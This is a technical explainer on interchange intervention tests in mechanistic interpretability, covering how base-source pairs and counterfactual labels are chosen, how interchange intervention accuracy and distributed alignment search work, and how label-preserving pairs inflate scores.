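# Choosing base–source pairs and counterfactual labels for interchange intervention tests

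## What an interchange intervention test is

An interchange intervention test is an experiment to find out how a neural network computes its output. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm that might describe the computation, then picks one of its variables and the part of the network that supposedly holds that variable's value. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activity of that part with its activity on a different input, and compares the new output with the algorithm's output after the corresponding replacement. Agreement over many pairs of inputs is evidence that the part plays the variable's role in the computation. The strength of that evidence depends on which pairs the researcher chose and which output counted as correct for each.

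The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts introduced it in 2020 while studying how language models handle negation and word meaning. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made it the last step of a longer procedure, in which researchers state a hypothesis, search for the places in the network that match it, and then verify the match by swapping. A 2022 paper from the same group added the accuracy score now in general use. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added a way of learning what to swap, and treats the operation as identical to what others call activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025),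 published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, set out the general theory and brought a wide range of interpretability methods under one set of definitions.

### The network, the causal model and the alignment

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, until it could add any three whole numbers from 1 to 10 without error. A prompt such as "4+2+8=" is split into six tokens, and a token's place in that sequence is its *token position*. The network processes the tokens in twelve stages, called *layers*. After each layer, it holds a vector of 768 numbers, called *activations*, at every token position. A *site* is any location where a researcher could intervene, such as the vector after layer 7 at the last token position.

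The network's perfect accuracy doesn't show how it adds the three numbers. It might sum the first two and then add the third, start with the last two, or combine all three at once. Each of these is a *high-level causal model*, a small explicit algorithm with named variables and a rule for computing each variable from the others. The first model has inputs X, Y and Z, an intermediate variable P = X + Y, and an output P + Z. Pîslar and colleagues wrote seven such models, in which P stands for X, Y, Z, one of the three two-number sums, or the total. All seven give the right answer on all 1,000 possible inputs, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them. They differ only in what happens when someone changes P partway through the computation.

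An *alignment* is the claim that a given part of the network's activations carries a given variable. Formally, it consists of that part and a function that translates its activations into values of the variable. For an intermediate variable, the researcher only has to choose the part, because the inputs then determine the translation, as Geiger and colleagues explain in the 2025 theory. For example, P is 6 on the input "4+2+8=", so whatever activation appears in the chosen part during that input stands for P = 6. If two inputs with different values of P produced the same activation there, the alignment would already have failed.

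### One swap, side by side

In this example, the network processes the *base input*, (4, 2, 8), while part of its activation is replaced with the corresponding part from its run on the *source input*, (3, 9, 7). Some papers call these inputs the recipient and the donor. An *interchange intervention* runs a model on the base while holding one variable or activation at the value it takes on the source. The definition applies to both the causal model and the network, so the two runs can be compared.

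| Step | Causal model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Run on the base (4, 2, 8) | P = 4 + 2 = 6; output 6 + 8 = 14 | Some activation *a* appears at the site; output 14 |
| Run on the source (3, 9, 7) | P = 3 + 9 = 12; output 12 + 7 = 19 | Some activation *a′* appears at the site; output 19 |
| Run on the base again, with the swap | Set P to 12; Z is still 8 | Overwrite *a* with *a′*; let the rest of the run continue |
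| Compare | Output 12 + 8 = 20 | The swap succeeds if the output is 20 |

The inputs come from a worked example by Pîslar and colleagues. They print 11 for the source's P, 18 for its output and 19 for the result of the swap, but 3 + 9 is 12, so the correct figures are 12, 19 and 20.

The 20 is the *counterfactual label*, the causal model's output under the interchange intervention, and it serves as the right answer for the network. Simple arithmetic gives this label before the network is run, but the network's own output has to be observed. The possible outcomes for this pair are easy to tell apart. An output of 14 suggests that the swap transferred nothing relevant to the output, and 19 suggests that it carried over the source's whole answer.

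Both failures occur in a tiny adding network that Geiger and colleagues constructed in 2021. Its hidden layer has three units, which hold X + Y, X + Y + Z, and Z, but its output depends on the second unit alone. A *probe*, a small model trained to read information out of activations, would recover X + Y perfectly from the first unit. Yet replacing that unit's 6 with the source's 12 leaves the output at 14, while replacing the second unit's value with the source's changes the output to 19. The swaps therefore show, as a probe cannot, that the network doesn't use the first unit's X + Y to compute its output.

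The replacement vector comes from a real run because nobody knows in advance which vector would mean "P is 12". Running the network on the source input produces a vector, and the causal model specifies what it should represent. This limits what the test covers, because interchange interventions only put the network in states assembled from its own activations on actual inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) therefore defines a weaker notion, "interchange abstraction", for cases where nobody can check arbitrary states.

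### From single swaps to a score

*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of base–source pairs on which the network, after the swap, gives the counterfactual label. Write *D* for the set of pairs, *b* for a base and *s* for a source. Let *N* with the subscript *A ← s* be the network with site *A* held at its value on the source, and let *C* with the subscript *P ← s* be the causal model with P held at its value on the source. Then

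$$
\mathrm{IIA}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{A\leftarrow s}(b)=C_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]
$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. For language models, agreement usually means that the token the network ranks highest is the label.

The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs. These cover every possible intervention on P in the causal model, because an intervention only sets P to a value, every value from 2 to 20 occurs on some source, and every setting of the remaining inputs occurs on some base. If the network passed on every pair, each intervention on P would have a counterpart at the site with the same effect on the output. If the same held for the other variables, the causal model would be an *abstraction* of the network, a simplified description that stays correct under intervention.

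A model with several intermediate variables also needs swaps that change more than one of them at once, each from its own source, so the number of tests grows quickly. The 2025 theory includes an example task in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the output is true if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes there are only 81 inputs, but there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for each of the two intermediate variables, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for changing both together. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that passes all of these tests.

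Trained networks seldom pass every swap, and a single failure refutes exact abstraction. IIA instead measures the degree of agreement. In the 2025 theory, it is the expected rate of agreement under a probability distribution over interventions that the researcher chooses. The 2023 definition by Geiger and colleagues gives equal weight to every combination of inputs, while Pîslar and colleagues average over a dataset of pairs, so scores that are both called IIA can measure different quantities. Drawing more pairs at random brings a score closer to the average for the chosen distribution, but it doesn't make that distribution a harder test. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) note in *PLOT* that even a high score supports the match on the evaluated pairs and does not by itself establish an abstraction.

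The choice of pairs strongly affects what IIA measures. If every base is its own source, each swap replaces an activation with itself, and IIA reduces to ordinary task accuracy. A network that adds perfectly would then score 100% for any variable at any site. Real datasets are rarely this extreme, but swaps that leave the label unchanged raise IIA in a similar way.

Even the pair in the table can't distinguish the hypothesis that a site holds X + Y from the hypothesis that it holds Y + Z. Moving X + Y from source to base gives 12 + 8 = 20, and moving Y + Z gives 4 + (9 + 7) = 20. The two results match because the source's first and third numbers are each one lower than the base's. A dataset made up only of such pairs would give a site the same score under either hypothesis.

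Scores in the middle of the range are the hardest to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an alignment that succeeds on 70% of swaps is mostly right or could be a completely misleading account of the network, which can't be determined from the percentage alone. According to *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a near-perfect score may mean the hypothesis is already adequate and a chance-level score means the alignment is probably uninformative, but any score in between requires checking which pairs failed.

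### Swapping a whole vector or part of one

A *full-vector swap* copies the entire activation vector at a site from the source run into the base run. Geiger and colleagues used this method in 2021 to test the language model BERT, one layer and token position at a time. It needs no training, but it moves everything stored in the vector, so a site that holds P alongside other information may pass or fail because of the other information.

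*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns which part of the activation vector to swap. It looks for a rotation of the vector that makes a chosen number of coordinates represent the variable, swaps only those coordinates, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent trains the rotation on base–source pairs and their counterfactual labels, so that the network's output after the swap comes closer to the label. The network and the causal model stay fixed during training.

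The swap itself is a short formula. If *h* with subscript *b* or *s* is the activation vector on the base or the source, and the columns of *W* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the chosen subspace, the new activation is

$$
h_{\text{new}} = h_b + WW^{\top}(h_s-h_b).
$$

Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value. When the subspace is the whole space, the formula gives a full-vector swap.

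The rotation matters because a network may not store each variable in its own neuron. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a two-neuron network that computes whether two inputs are both true. Each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs, equivalent to rotating the coordinate axes by 20 degrees. With the base (false, true) and the source (true, true), replacing the base's first input with the source's should make the output true, but swapping the first neuron's value leaves it false. After the axes are rotated back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate gives the right output on every pair, because that coordinate holds only the first input.

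In the addition network, Pîslar and colleagues ran DAS at every layer, using a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,608 numbers across the six token positions. Up to layer 4 they could locate X, Y and Z separately, which suggests that the network had not yet added anything. Over the following layers, each two-number sum correctly predicted the results of only some swaps, and X + Y did so more often than the other two. By layer 11 they could locate only the total. The total also scored perfectly at every earlier layer, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because swapping the total predicts the source's own answer, so any subspace that carries over everything relevant to the output will pass. Pîslar and colleagues call the model with only the total the trivial model.

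DAS remains a standard point of comparison. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compares its own method with DAS and notes that DAS requires an executable causal model and a curated list of pairs with known counterfactual answers in advance. DAS uses these pairs to select a subspace, which is then scored, usually on a held-out set of the same kind. If the training pairs do not distinguish X + Y from Y + Z, DAS may select a subspace for the wrong sum, and test pairs with the same defect will not reveal the error.

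## How the causal model supplies the counterfactual label

The addition example follows a general procedure, which gives the counterfactual label for any variable V in four steps:

1. Run the causal model on the source input and note the value of V.
2. Run the causal model on the base input, but fix V at the value from step 1 and ignore the rule that normally computes it.
3. Recompute every variable that depends on V, directly or through other variables. All the others keep their base values.
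4. Write the output as the string the network should emit in response to the base prompt.

Geiger's online tutorial, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, performs the first three steps with a single line of code. Its example is the earlier task of comparing two pairs. In the base BBCD, only the first pair matches, so the answer is false. In the source ABCC, only the second pair matches, so the answer is also false. When the source's value for the first pair ("no match") is moved into the base, neither pair matches, so the label is true.

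Step 4 needs care when the same answer takes different forms in different prompts. *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, by Muratore and Mathis, gives a multiple-choice example. The base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the correct answer is the second option, C. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the correct answer is the fourth option, D. If the variable is the position of the correct option, the counterfactual label is A, the fourth letter in the base prompt. A tester who copied D from the source would mark a correct result as a failure.

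### The price-bracket example

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt gave a lower price, an upper price and an amount, and told Alpaca to say yes only if the amount was between the two prices. Alpaca answered about 85% of these prompts correctly.

Wu and colleagues wrote four causal models that solve the task. The simplest has one intermediate variable, L, which is true if the amount is above the lower bound. The model outputs Yes only if L is true and the amount is below the upper bound. It applies to their sample pair as follows.

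| Run of the causal model | L: above the lower bound? | Below the upper bound? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: is 9.50 in [3.50, 8.50]? | 9.50 > 3.50, true | 9.50 < 8.50, false | No |
| Base: is 1.50 in [2.50, 7.50]? | 1.50 > 2.50, false | 1.50 < 7.50, true | No |
| Base with L from the source | true | 1.50 < 7.50, true | Yes |

Both prompts have the answer No, the source because its amount is too high and the base because its amount is too low. The swap removes the base's only reason for No, so the counterfactual label is Yes. The upper-bound check in the last row still uses the base's numbers because it doesn't depend on L. Also carrying over the source's failed upper-bound check would give No, which is the label for a different intervention.

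The order of the two prompts matters. If 9.50 in [3.50, 8.50] is the base, it receives L = false from the other prompt, and the label is No, the same as both ordinary answers. The pair is therefore a demanding test only when this prompt is the source, and tests nothing when it is the base. In some addition examples, both orders give a label that differs from both ordinary answers. Wu's *A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction* swaps the sum of the first two numbers between (1 + 2) + 3 and (2 + 3) + 4, whose ordinary answers are 6 and 9. The label is 8 when the first is the base and 7 when the second is.

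### Sorting pairs by three outputs

Each pair has three outputs: the base's answer, the source's answer and the counterfactual label. Which of these match determines what a successful test can rule out. If the label matches the base's answer, a success can't rule out that the intervention changed nothing, and if it matches the source's answer, a success can't rule out that the intervention copied everything from the source. The three outputs can match or differ in five ways, from all different to all the same.

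| The label equals | "Nothing moved" | "Everything was copied" | Pairs in the toy example | Failures in the toy example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers | passes | passes | 9 | 0 |
| The base's answer only | passes | fails | 3 | 1 |
| The source's answer only | fails | passes | 3 | 1 |
| Neither, and the two answers agree | fails | fails | 1 | 1 |
| Neither, and the two answers differ | fails | fails | 0 | – |

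The toy example comes from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced IIA. The network computes whether two inputs are both true, and it is right on all four input combinations. The alignment pairs each of its two hidden units with one of the inputs. The four combinations give 16 ordered pairs, and swapping each variable separately on every pair gives 32 tests. The network passes 26, for an IIA of 81.25%.

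The table breaks down the 16 tests for the first variable, and the second variable gives the same counts. The network passes 13 of the 16. A network that ignored every swap would pass 12, and so would one that always gave the source's answer. The real network passes the nine easiest tests, which both of these trivial networks would also pass. It fails the only test that both would fail, which has base (false, true) and source (true, false).

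A success in either of the last two rows is the strongest single observation the test can yield. The network doesn't give that output on the base or the source alone, so it has to combine something from each in the way the causal model predicts. A success in the third row could mean that the swap copied the finished answer, and a success in the second could mean that it did nothing. *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* notes that such a composite label isn't a plausible answer to the source prompt, so the network's ordinary probabilities on that prompt provide little signal for training an alignment toward it.

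A match with the label is also stronger evidence when more answers are possible. The price task has only two, so a swap that disrupted Alpaca and turned No into Yes would pass. When the answer is a number, a swap is less likely to produce the label by accident. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates its test with the base 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47. The variable is the carry from the units column, which is 1 in the base and 0 in the source. Removing the carry from the base changes the answer from 42 to 32, while the source's answer is 77. Failures are informative too, since 42 would suggest that the swap had no effect and 77 that it transferred the source's whole answer. In the price example, either fault would produce No. A label that differs from both the base and source answers can still fit more than one variable, as the label 20 did in the earlier addition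 pair.

Muratore and Mathis counted these outcomes on 44 multiple-choice pairs whose label matched neither the base's answer letter nor the source's. They swapped a subspace or the whole vector at the last token position in layer 17 of a small Gemma 2 model.

| What they swapped | Output is the label | Output is the source's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| Whole vector | 45.5% | 13.6% |
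| Nothing | 0.0% | 6.8% |

The DAS result is good evidence that the subspace carries a position, because the network outputs the label on more than three-quarters of the pairs and outputs the source's letter no more often than it does without a swap. The middle row shows why the phrase "everything was copied" can mislead. Even after a full-vector swap, the network often output the letter at the source's position in the *base* prompt, presumably because later layers still had to look that letter up.

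Testers can also choose the answer strings so that a copied answer is easy to recognise. In another experiment, Muratore and Mathis put the source's option letters in lower case and kept the base's in capitals. No learned subspace made the network answer with the source's lower-case letter on any of the 150 pairs. But when the source had letters and the base had digits, copying the whole vector made the network answer with the source's letter on 44% of pairs.

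### What a failed match can mean

The label depends on the chosen variable. If the tester swaps the whole price bracket instead of L, the label is No, because 1.50 is outside [3.50, 8.50]. The label also depends on every rule between the variable and the output. A success supports all of these steps together, and a failure doesn't show which one is wrong.

The toy network shows why. Write *x*₁ and *x*₂ for its inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden units are

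$$
h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.50\,x_2,
$$

and it outputs true when their sum exceeds 1. On the ordinary input (true, true) the sum is 1.05, just enough. Now take the base (false, true) and replace *h*₁ with its value on the source (true, false). The causal model has two true values and gives true. The network has 0.45 from the source and 0.50 from the base, and 0.95 falls short of 1.

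The failed swap is equally compatible with two diagnoses. The first is that the alignment is at fault, because each unit holds a trace of the other input and the network relies on it. Raising the two main weights to 0.51 would make all 32 swaps succeed. The second is that the units are fine and the output rule is too strict. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would do the same without changing the hidden units. Geiger and colleagues in effect made both kinds of adjustment by training the network to give the causal model's label after a swap. One update brought IIA to 100% and left the four ordinary answers unchanged.

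An ordinary mistake by the network can also cause a mismatch. The causal models for the price task are never wrong, whereas Alpaca gets about one prompt in seven wrong. *MIB* removes this source of failure by dropping every example in which the network answers the base or the source incorrectly. Wu and colleagues measured how much it matters, using the causal model with a variable for each bound. The best IIA was 0.86 on the full test set, 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca answered correctly, and still 0.71 on prompts that it answered incorrectly. They took the last figure as a sign that Alpaca processes both kinds of prompt in the same way and narrowly misses the right answer on some. (Other researchers take the labels from the network's own answers.)

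### Causal models with the same labels get the same score

Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only the causal model's output, not its variables, its rules or the graph that connects them. Two causal models that give the same labels on a list of pairs therefore get the same score at any given site, even if they differ internally.

The price task contains such a case. Wu and colleagues tested a model with L alone and another that adds a second variable, R, which is true if the amount is below the upper bound. The second model outputs Yes if L and R are both true. When the tester swaps only L, the two models agree on every possible pair, since both combine the source's L with the base's upper-bound check. To separate them, the tester has to swap R, which exists only in the second model.

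Wu and colleagues report a best IIA of 0.90 for the model with L and 0.86 for the model with L and R. This gap doesn't justify preferring the simpler model, because the scores come from different sets of swaps. Wu and colleagues suggest that the second score is lower because aligning two variables at once is harder.

The general measure of approximate abstraction that Geiger and colleagues defined in 2025 allows a stricter comparison than IIA, because it can compare the values of all the causal model's variables after an intervention. IIA is the special case that compares only the output.

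IIA can also be computed in more than one way when a causal model has several variables. Li and colleagues count a pair as a success only if the swap gives the right output for every variable. The toy network's six failures fall on six different pairs, so under this definition it passes 10 of 16 pairs. Its IIA drops from 81.25% to 62.5%, although the network, alignment and labels are unchanged.

Only the labels matter, so the tester doesn't strictly need an executable algorithm. Muratore and Mathis instead list the answers that the variable can produce and give a rule for which one to expect after a swap. For the position of the right option, the list is the option letters in the prompt. For the carry in 47 + 28, the list is 75 with the carry and 65 without it, and writing it takes as much knowledge of addition as writing the algorithm would.

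### Deciding whether the output matches

When the answer is a single token, the tester can take the network's highest-ranked token as its answer. Wu (2023) does this over the whole vocabulary in *Boundless DAS*, a tutorial that reproduces the price experiment for L. Any token other than the expected one counts as a failure, including tokens that are neither yes nor no. Under this rule, the learned subspace passes on 96% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

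The label string has to follow the prompt's instructions. When Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", the causal model's variables stayed the same, but the wording of every label changed. The subspaces they had learned with the old wording still reached an IIA of 0.83. Scores dropped mainly in the top layers at the last token, where Alpaca had apparently begun to turn its answer into a particular word.

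Answers that span several tokens are harder to score. In their carry experiments, where each sum spans three tokens, Muratore and Mathis scored the same swaps by two rules. Under the benchmark's rule, the network generates freely, and a swap succeeds if the label appears in the output. The restricted rule compares only two listed sums, such as 75 and 65, and a swap succeeds if the network gives the expected one the higher probability. At layer 19, the subspace scored 46.3% by the first rule and 71.3% by the second. The swap often shifted the relative probability of the two sums in the right direction, but the network then generated neither.

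The 25-point difference is easy to misread because a guess between two answers is right half the time, which makes 71.3% much less impressive than it looks. The restricted rule is suitable for finding out whether the swap moved the carry at all. Free generation is the relevant test of whether the causal model describes the network's behaviour, because a causal model of addition never produces a number other than those two answers.

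The choice of rule can reverse which method scores higher. At layer 20, Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace with a reward for keeping probability on the two listed sums, and another with a reward only for dividing that probability correctly. The first scored slightly higher under free generation (45.9% against 45.3%), but the second scored higher under the restricted rule (73.1% against 68.9%).

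One useful check is to measure how much probability the listed answers hold after the intervention. Muratore and Mathis did this in a related experiment that wrote a requested carry directly into the subspace instead of taking it from a source. With one method, the two sums kept 66% of the probability, and the success rates under the restricted and free rules were close, at 77.3% and 75.0%. With the other, the sums kept only 29%, so the restricted rule compared two answers that the network was unlikely to give, and the rates were 93.2% and 63.7%.

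Scoring only the first token removes the need to continue the answer correctly, but it can merge different answers. For questions about a city's country, continent or language, Muratore and Mathis reduced each answer in their list to its first token, so answers that begin with the same token became a single entry. If the tokenizer splits "United States" and "United Kingdom" after "United", the two are indistinguishable, and a swap that moved the wrong country could count as a success. The tester should therefore shorten the base's answer, the source's answer and the label before comparing them, since strings that differ in full may share a first token, which can put the pair in a different row of the table.

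## Swaps that leave the label unchanged, and how they inflate accuracy

In the toy example, a network whose output never changed after a swap would still pass 12 of the 16 tests, because in those 12 the counterfactual label is the same as the base's answer. To isolate the effect of an intervention, Geiger and colleagues' 2021 study of BERT singled out pairs for which the intervention changes the causal model's output. They called these pairs "impactful", but a more descriptive name is *label-changing pairs*.

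Write *C*(*b*) for the causal model's ordinary answer to the base, and *V* for the variable under test. Then

$$
\text{label-changing: } C_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\neq C(b), \qquad \text{label-preserving: } C_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=C(b).
$$

The definition uses only the causal model, so a tester can sort pairs by whether the swap changes the label before running the network. This depends on the variable as well as the pair. In the price example, swapping L changes the label, but swapping the whole bracket doesn't.

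### Collision and masking

A swap can leave the label unchanged for two reasons. In a *collision*, the base and the source give the variable the same value. The sums (4, 2, 8) and (5, 1, 9) both have P = 6, so moving P from one to the other changes nothing in the causal model. In *masking*, the two values differ, but the rest of the base makes the difference irrelevant. If the amount in a price prompt is above the upper bound, the answer is No whether L is true or false.

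Every label-preserving swap is either a collision, where the base and source values match, or a case of masking, where they differ but the label stays the same. A tester can fix a collision by picking another source. When the variable has only two values, however, masking depends only on the base, so changing the source won't help.

The collision rate depends on how many values the variable has and how evenly they occur. If the tester draws base and source independently, the probability of a collision is the sum of the squared probabilities of the values. The sum of two numbers from 1 to 10 has 19 possible values, and two random inputs have the same sum only 6.7% of the time. With a true-or-false variable, base and source collide at least half the time, however its values are distributed.

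A label-preserving swap may still change the network's answer. Even in a collision, the source's activation usually differs from the base's in other ways, and a subspace that carries more than the intended variable can transfer some of those differences. These failures are informative, which is why a test should include some label-preserving swaps.

### Splitting the score

Let *p* be the share of label-changing pairs in a dataset. Sorting the terms of the IIA sum into label-changing and label-preserving pairs, and dividing each group by its own size, gives

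$$
\mathrm{IIA}=p\,A_{\text{change}}+(1-p)\,A_{\text{preserve}},
$$

where each *A* is the accuracy on that group. Now leave the network alone, and suppose that it answers every base correctly. It gives the base's answer every time, which is always right on preserving pairs and always wrong on changing ones. Its score is therefore 1 − *p*.

A network that makes mistakes needs a small correction. In a task with only two answers, a wrong answer to the base is automatically the right label on a changing pair. If the network answers a share *a* of bases correctly, and errs equally often on both kinds of pair, doing nothing earns

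$$
a(1-p)+(1-a)p.
$$

For Alpaca, with *a* = 0.85, this comes to 15% even when every pair changes the label.

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, also removed this remainder. They studied language models that learn a classification task from examples in the prompt. The source prompt's examples used the answer words "true" and "false", and the base prompt's used "cat" and "dog" for the same two classes. If the model works out the class before choosing the word, moving the class from a source answered "true" should make the model answer "cat" on the base. They paired such a source only with bases that the model had originally answered "dog", whether or not that answer was correct. The label therefore always differed from the model's original output, and an intervention that changed nothing scored exactly zero.

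That choice makes their results easy to interpret. When they swapped the last token's vector in layers 1 to 17 of Gemma-7B, the model mostly kept answering "dog" and rarely gave the predicted word. In layers 18 to 20, the success rate reached at least 70% in nearly all settings. In later layers, the model increasingly gave the source's own answer, "true". If the bases had been drawn evenly from both answers, swaps in the early layers would have scored about 50% without changing the model's answer, and the rise in the middle layers would have looked much smaller.

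### Masking in a conjunction

Masking can push the score of an idle network close to 100%. Suppose a causal model has *n* true-or-false inputs and outputs true only if all are true. Each input is independently true with probability one half, and the tester pairs bases and sources at random and swaps the first input.

The label changes only if two conditions hold. The first input must differ between base and source, which has probability 1/2. The other *n* − 1 inputs of the base must also all be true, which has probability 2^−(*n*−1), because a single false one keeps the output false whatever happens to the first. So

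$$
p=\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-(n-1)}=2^{-n}.
$$

| Inputs | Collision | Masking | Label changes | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 46.9% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The two-input row is the toy example. With five inputs, an alignment that matches no causal variable scores about 97%, which would be taken as strong evidence in most papers.

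*MIB* warns that naive ways of sampling pairs can "undersample or exclude crucial settings", and random sampling can do both for the conjunction. With five inputs, a thousand random pairs contain about 31 that change the label, too few to measure accuracy on them precisely. With ten inputs, a thousand pairs contain one on average, and more than a third of such datasets contain none. Choosing bases in which the other inputs are all true solves the problem at once, whereas drawing more random pairs helps only slowly.

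The same imbalance affects training. When 97% of the labels that DAS trains on are the base's own answers, a subspace with no effect on the output already fits nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns the subspace's size. In some of their runs the subspace shrank to size zero, which they took as a sign that the site played no significant causal role. Swapping a subspace of size zero leaves the network unchanged, so such a run would still score 97% on the five-input conjunction.

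Masking comes from the rule that combines the variables, so some tasks don't have it. In the task of comparing two pairs of shapes, changing whether the first pair matches always flips the output, so only a collision can leave the label unchanged.

### Collisions in the carry test

The carry in two-digit addition can't be masked either, because adding or removing it always shifts the answer by 10, as when 42 became 32 in *MIB*'s example. The score of an intervention that does nothing therefore depends only on how often base and source agree about the carry, which can be found by counting.

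There are 100 combinations of two units digits. None of those that begin with 0 produces a carry, one of those that begin with 1 does (1 + 9), and so on up to nine that begin with 9. That makes 45. (One passage in *MIB* has the carry start only above 10, which would leave out 5 + 5, but a figure caption gives the right rule.) For two sums drawn independently, the probability that exactly one has a carry is

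$$
2\times 0.45\times 0.55=0.495.
$$

Random pairs therefore change the label 49.5% of the time, and doing nothing earns 50.5%.

*MIB* uses random pairs for half of its carry test. For the other half it uses pairs in which the carry always changes. Across the whole test,

$$
p=\tfrac12(0.495+1)=0.7475,
$$

so a network that is left alone should score about 25%. This assumes that all units digits stay equally common after *MIB* has dropped the sums that the network gets wrong. Gemma 2 answered only 65% of the additions correctly, and sums with a carry may be harder for it. But even if only 35% of the remaining sums had a carry, the figure would rise just to 27%.

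In one sentence, *MIB* mistakenly describes the second group as pairs that do *not* change the carry. Its own example contradicts this, since the base is 17 + 75, where 7 + 5 carries, and the source is 11 + 71, where 1 + 1 doesn't. *MIB* then explains that these pairs always require a change in the output, and confirms in an appendix that they add a carry where the base has none and remove it where the base has one. Taken literally, the mistaken sentence would make *p* about 25% and the floor, the score for doing nothing, about 75%. *MIB*'s best result for the carry, 65% for DAS on Llama 3.1, would then be worse than no swap.

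When every pair changes the carry, a swap that has no effect cannot score, but one that copies the source's whole answer can. For example, removing the carry from 17 + 75 gives 82, which is also the answer to the source, 11 + 71. *MIB* reports what looks like this effect in Llama 3.1. On these pairs, the carry seemed to appear in the middle layers at the last token, but the swaps failed completely on random pairs. *MIB* therefore concludes that the site probably held the tens digit of the answer, which is perfectly correlated with the carry in the carry-changing pairs. If all the carry-changing pairs resemble the printed example, copying the whole answer would score about 50% on the combined test, twice as much as doing nothing.

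### One alignment, several scores

Because *p* depends on which pairs are used, the same alignment in the same network can get very different scores. Suppose that swaps at site A give the right label on 60% of changing pairs and 95% of preserving pairs. Site B carries the variable more reliably, but swapping there also disturbs other information, and these swaps give the right label on 70% of both kinds of pair. The accuracies are invented, but the second and third values of *p* come from the carry test.

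| Pairs | *p* | No swap | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly label-preserving | 20% | 80% | 88% | 70% |
| Random sums | 49.5% | 50.5% | 78% | 70% |
| *MIB*'s mixture | 74.75% | 25% | 69% | 70% |
| All label-changing | 100% | 0% | 60% | 70% |

Site A's score falls by 28 points from top to bottom, although nothing about the site has changed. The order of the two sites also reverses at a *p* of about 71%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the benchmarks *MIB* and RAVEL, which tests facts about entities such as cities, rank methods by how often the output matches the label. Such a ranking can depend on the mixture of pairs.

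In the table, accuracy within each group is fixed, but in real data it can vary between pair sets. In the carry test, for example, swaps that worked on one set of label-changing pairs failed on random sums. Comparing scores from different pair sets therefore requires knowing *p* for each set, but knowing *p* isn't enough to make the scores comparable.

With *p* in hand, a reader can at least find limits for the accuracy on changing pairs. The lower limit assumes that the network passed every preserving pair, and the upper limit assumes that it failed as many of them as the total allows. For Llama 3.1's 65% on the carry test,

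$$
\frac{0.65-0.2525}{0.7475}\approx 53\%,\qquad \frac{0.65}{0.7475}\approx 87\%.
$$

Given the published score, swapping the subspace could change the carry barely half the time or nearly always. Reporting accuracy separately for swaps that change the label and swaps that leave it unchanged would show which.

*MIB* fixes the source that goes with each base. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition run on the benchmark, explains that this keeps evaluation consistent. Two methods tested on the same variable and the same network therefore have the same *p*, because filtering leaves the same examples for both. But *p* may differ between two variables, even on the same list of pairs.

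In *MIB*'s multiple-choice task, an intervention that changes nothing scores much higher on one variable than on the other. The variables are the position of the correct option and the letter of the answer. The source prompt moves the correct option, replaces the option letters, or does both. When only the letters change, base and source have the same position, so swapping the position leaves the label unchanged. *MIB* averages the three kinds of pair, so changing nothing scores about 33% for the position. It scores close to zero for the letter, because the source's letter almost always differs from the base's. On Gemma 2, DAS averages 95% for the letter and 77% for the position, but the true gap is wider than 18 points because the position has the higher baseline.

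*MIB*'s version of RAVEL includes masking by design. Its variables are a city's country, continent and language, and only half of the base prompts ask about the variable being swapped. If the prompt asks for the continent of Paris, swapping in another city's country should leave the answer as Europe. At least half of the swaps therefore preserve the label. *MIB* includes them because a good subspace for the country should not change the continent. Collisions may raise the share above half, since two cities often lie on the same continent. At the best layer of Gemma 2, DAS scores higher on the continent (85%) than on the country (67%) or the language (70%). Some of that lead could come from collisions, unless the sampling excluded pairs of cities that share a continent.

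### Balancing labels does not balance changes

In the 2023 paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues report balancing their datasets for the shape-comparison task across the two output labels. This guards against an alignment that pushes the network towards one answer regardless of the input, since always answering "true" is then right only half the time, but it doesn't determine *p*.

Suppose that the second pair of shapes matches in half of the inputs and the first pair in only 10%. The output is true half the time, both before and after the swap, because the second pair is balanced. But base and source differ on whether the first pair matches in only 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, so an intervention that has no effect scores 82%. To bring this down to 50%, the tester has to make the first pair match in half of the inputs too.

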